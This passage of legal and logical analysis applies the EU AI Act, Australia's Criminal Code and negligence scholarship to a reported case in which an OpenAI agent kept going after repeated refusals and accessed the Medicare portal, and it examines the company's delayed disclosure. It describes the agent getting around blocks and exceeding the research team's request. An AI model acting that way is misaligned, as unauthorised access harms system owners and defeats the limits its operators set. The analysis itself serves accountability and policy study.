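The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk system, in practice its developer, to evaluate the risks of the system's intended use and of its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

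To write this as a formula, let x be a use outside the intended purpose, and let zₓ stand for "the provider has evaluated the risks of x". The provider's duty is

□(¬[e]zₓ → [e]Vₑ) for every x with Pᵨ(x) ≥ t.

This is a duty to inquire into whatever a reasonable provider would expect. The duty to know in the hospital cases amounted to strict liability for ignorance. This duty is milder because it covers only likely uses and a provider can fulfil it by carrying out an evaluation, whatever the result.

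The violation constant has a subscript to show who broke the Act, which gives providers and deployers different duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must also inform the provider and stop using the system. That second duty begins when Pᵨ, given the deployer's evidence, reaches the threshold. Suppose a provider knows that its agent tends to get around blocks. If the instructions don't mention this, the deployer has no reason to expect trouble, and only the provider's violation, Vₑ, follows. If they do, a deployer who keeps using the agent anyway incurs Vᵣ. The warning thus passes a duty to the deployer, as Ann's message did to Uma.

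"Misuse" describes the Medicare breach poorly, because the research team made an innocent request and the agent went beyond it. The Act's separate requirement to identify the known and foreseeable risks of *intended* use fits better. The Act serves here only as a standard for comparison. It does not protect Australian websites, and it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Letting an agent loose on the live internet during training could arguably count as either exempt research or real-world testing.

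### The delay in reporting

The delay in reporting the breach raises a separate question from whether the breach was knowing, reckless or negligent. In the logic of knowledge-based obligation, a company ought to report an incident once it knows that reporting is good, and it cannot know this before it knows of the incident. The length of the delay therefore depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's.

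| Whose knowledge counts | When the duty began | Days until the email of 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 19 June | 83 |
| The security team's | by 12 August | at least 29 |
| The chief executive's | not public | not public |

Fortune's headline for *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) said the company "didn't know about" the incident "for months". This matches the second row, since the company had the record of the run but nobody had read it. The first row is right only if an agent's observations count as the company's own, as an employee's often do.

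There is a good case for an intermediate date. Under the 2025 proposal for scoring what a company knows, OpenAI had constructive knowledge as soon as an adequate and affordable procedure would have found the breach. Its security team found the breach, so a procedure existed. But the team began that search only after the Hugging Face incident, and searching billions of runs is expensive. Whether the search was affordable in June depends on its cost and error rate, which OpenAI has not published.

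OpenAI cannot use ignorance of the facts as an excuse for the 29 days after 12 August. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account. The company now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. If "report" means "report at some point", OpenAI did its duty on 10 September. But the explanation is weak, because an early warning followed by a full account has all the value of the full account alone and also lets the agency secure its system earlier. Waiting could be better only if a premature warning did serious harm, for instance by raising a false alarm.

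OpenAI's remarks on the wiki episode suggest that its staff may instead have known about the Medicare breach but not that it called for a warning. According to SiliconANGLE, the company had treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to write up in publications, whereas it put the Hugging Face breach through its incident response process and disclosed it the next day. It may have classed the Medicare breach as research too, though it has not said that this caused the delay. If it did, that would be a poor excuse, because ignorance of a duty normally doesn't excuse a breach of it.

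The email did not immediately give the Australian government knowledge either. It went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and nobody read it until the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. The email was enough if a duty to report only requires sending a message. But if the company had to make sure that the agency *knew*, which in Broersen's logic would be [c]Kₛu for company *c* and agency *s*, it needed to telephone someone. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI conceded on 6 October that it had botched the handling of the incident.

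The government recommends considering mandatory, time-bound reporting, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reported that the country will require AI companies to report hacks. The drafters have to choose when the reporting period starts. If it starts when the company becomes aware of a breach, a company that reads fewer logs has fewer duties, like the hospital without monitors. If it starts with the breach, a company can miss the deadline before it has any way of knowing. Combining a deadline with a duty to review logs avoids both problems. If companies must review their agents' logs every seven days and report what they find within three days, an agency learns of any breach the review can detect within ten days of its occurrence.

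### Whose mind counts in law

Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence for a person to cause unauthorised access to restricted data if they intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. On the public facts, nobody at OpenAI had this intention or knowledge. The agent may have had something like both, but it is not a person. The dispute about whether there was a hack also matters, because the offence covers only data behind an access control.

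So it is possible that nobody is guilty, even though OpenAI could easily have prevented the breach by running the agent without internet access. It knew that this would work, so it meets Naumov and Tao's counterfactual test and there is no responsibility gap in their sense. But like the driver who did not see the officer, it may have had no strong reason to take the precaution.

The Australian review recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence for such cases. Australia already has one for foreign bribery. Since 2024, a company has been guilty if an associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, whatever its managers knew, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A court need not find a guilty mind in the company, because the fault lies in the missing procedures. But the associate must still have committed bribery, which involves a state of mind. If legislators copy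 this offence for AI agents and keep the knowledge requirement of section 478.1, a court will have to decide whether the agent *knew* that its access was unauthorised. They can avoid this by defining the agent's part purely as an event, such as unauthorised access to a restricted system.

*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes another way to deal with the agent's missing mind. It uses three observable features of the system, treating goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent, the capacity to predict outcomes for foresight, and safety architecture for care. The purpose is to trace fault back to people and organisations, not to punish the system. For the Medicare agent, persistence after several refusals is evidence of goal-directedness, and the missing safeguards are evidence of a lack of care. Its capacity to predict outcomes corresponds to Pₐ, about which the public knows nothing. The safeguards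 belong in the engineers' row of the table because an agent does not choose its own safety architecture, so a lack of care in the design is evidence against those who designed it.

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst explained in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) why it is hard to hold users of AI negligent. Negligence depends on foreseeable harm, and users often cannot foresee which mistakes a system will make. Agents' mistakes are even harder to foresee because agents choose their own steps. A clinic that asked a purchased agent to research medical spending could hardly expect it to break into a government site, so by ρ's probabilities the clinic would usually be blameless. The argument applies less to OpenAI's research team, which had better access to the evidence than any customer.

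Another option is to hold the agent itself to a standard of conduct. Sunayana Rane's *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) proposes the reasonable person as a guide to the behaviour that developers should train and test for. This would give ρ a definite content. A reasonable researcher would stop after repeated refusals from a website and report that the figures are not available. One can apply the standard to a log without deciding what the agent believed, but the agent cannot pay damages or serve a sentence, so somebody else still has to answer for a breach.

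### The sceptics

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that AI programs have no intentions, so the law should apply objective standards of conduct and hold the people and companies behind the programs responsible. A sceptic can argue similarly that AI programs have no knowledge. If an agent "knows" whatever holds throughout its information set, then a smoke detector knows that there is smoke, but nobody would call a faulty detector reckless. On this view, the formulas use the vocabulary of blame for what is only a relation between inputs and facts.

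One can define an information set from the system's observations and actions alone, as with the drug dispensers, without assuming that the system has a mind. Whether the portal responded differently for restricted and open files is then a question of fact that one would answer from the logs. Courts ask a similar question about companies, which do not have minds either.

This reply works for negligence but is incomplete for the higher grades because, as with the hospital robot, the system may not have drawn the inferences that an ideal reasoner would. The 97% probability after four refusals is therefore ρ's, and we could treat it as Pₐ only with evidence that the model represented the refusals as a prohibition. Its written reasoning during the run could provide that evidence, for instance if it noted that it lacked permission and then continued. If it wrote no such note, that would prove little,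 because models do not write down everything that influences their actions.

The sceptics are also right that nothing in the formulas makes it appropriate to blame an agent. But the agent's grade can still matter, because it affects which check the engineers ought to have made before June, and so whether they were negligent in omitting it. If the agent went ahead after clear refusals, the likely defect is in what its training rewarded. If it misread an ambiguous error, the defect is in its understanding of websites, and a different safeguard would have helped.
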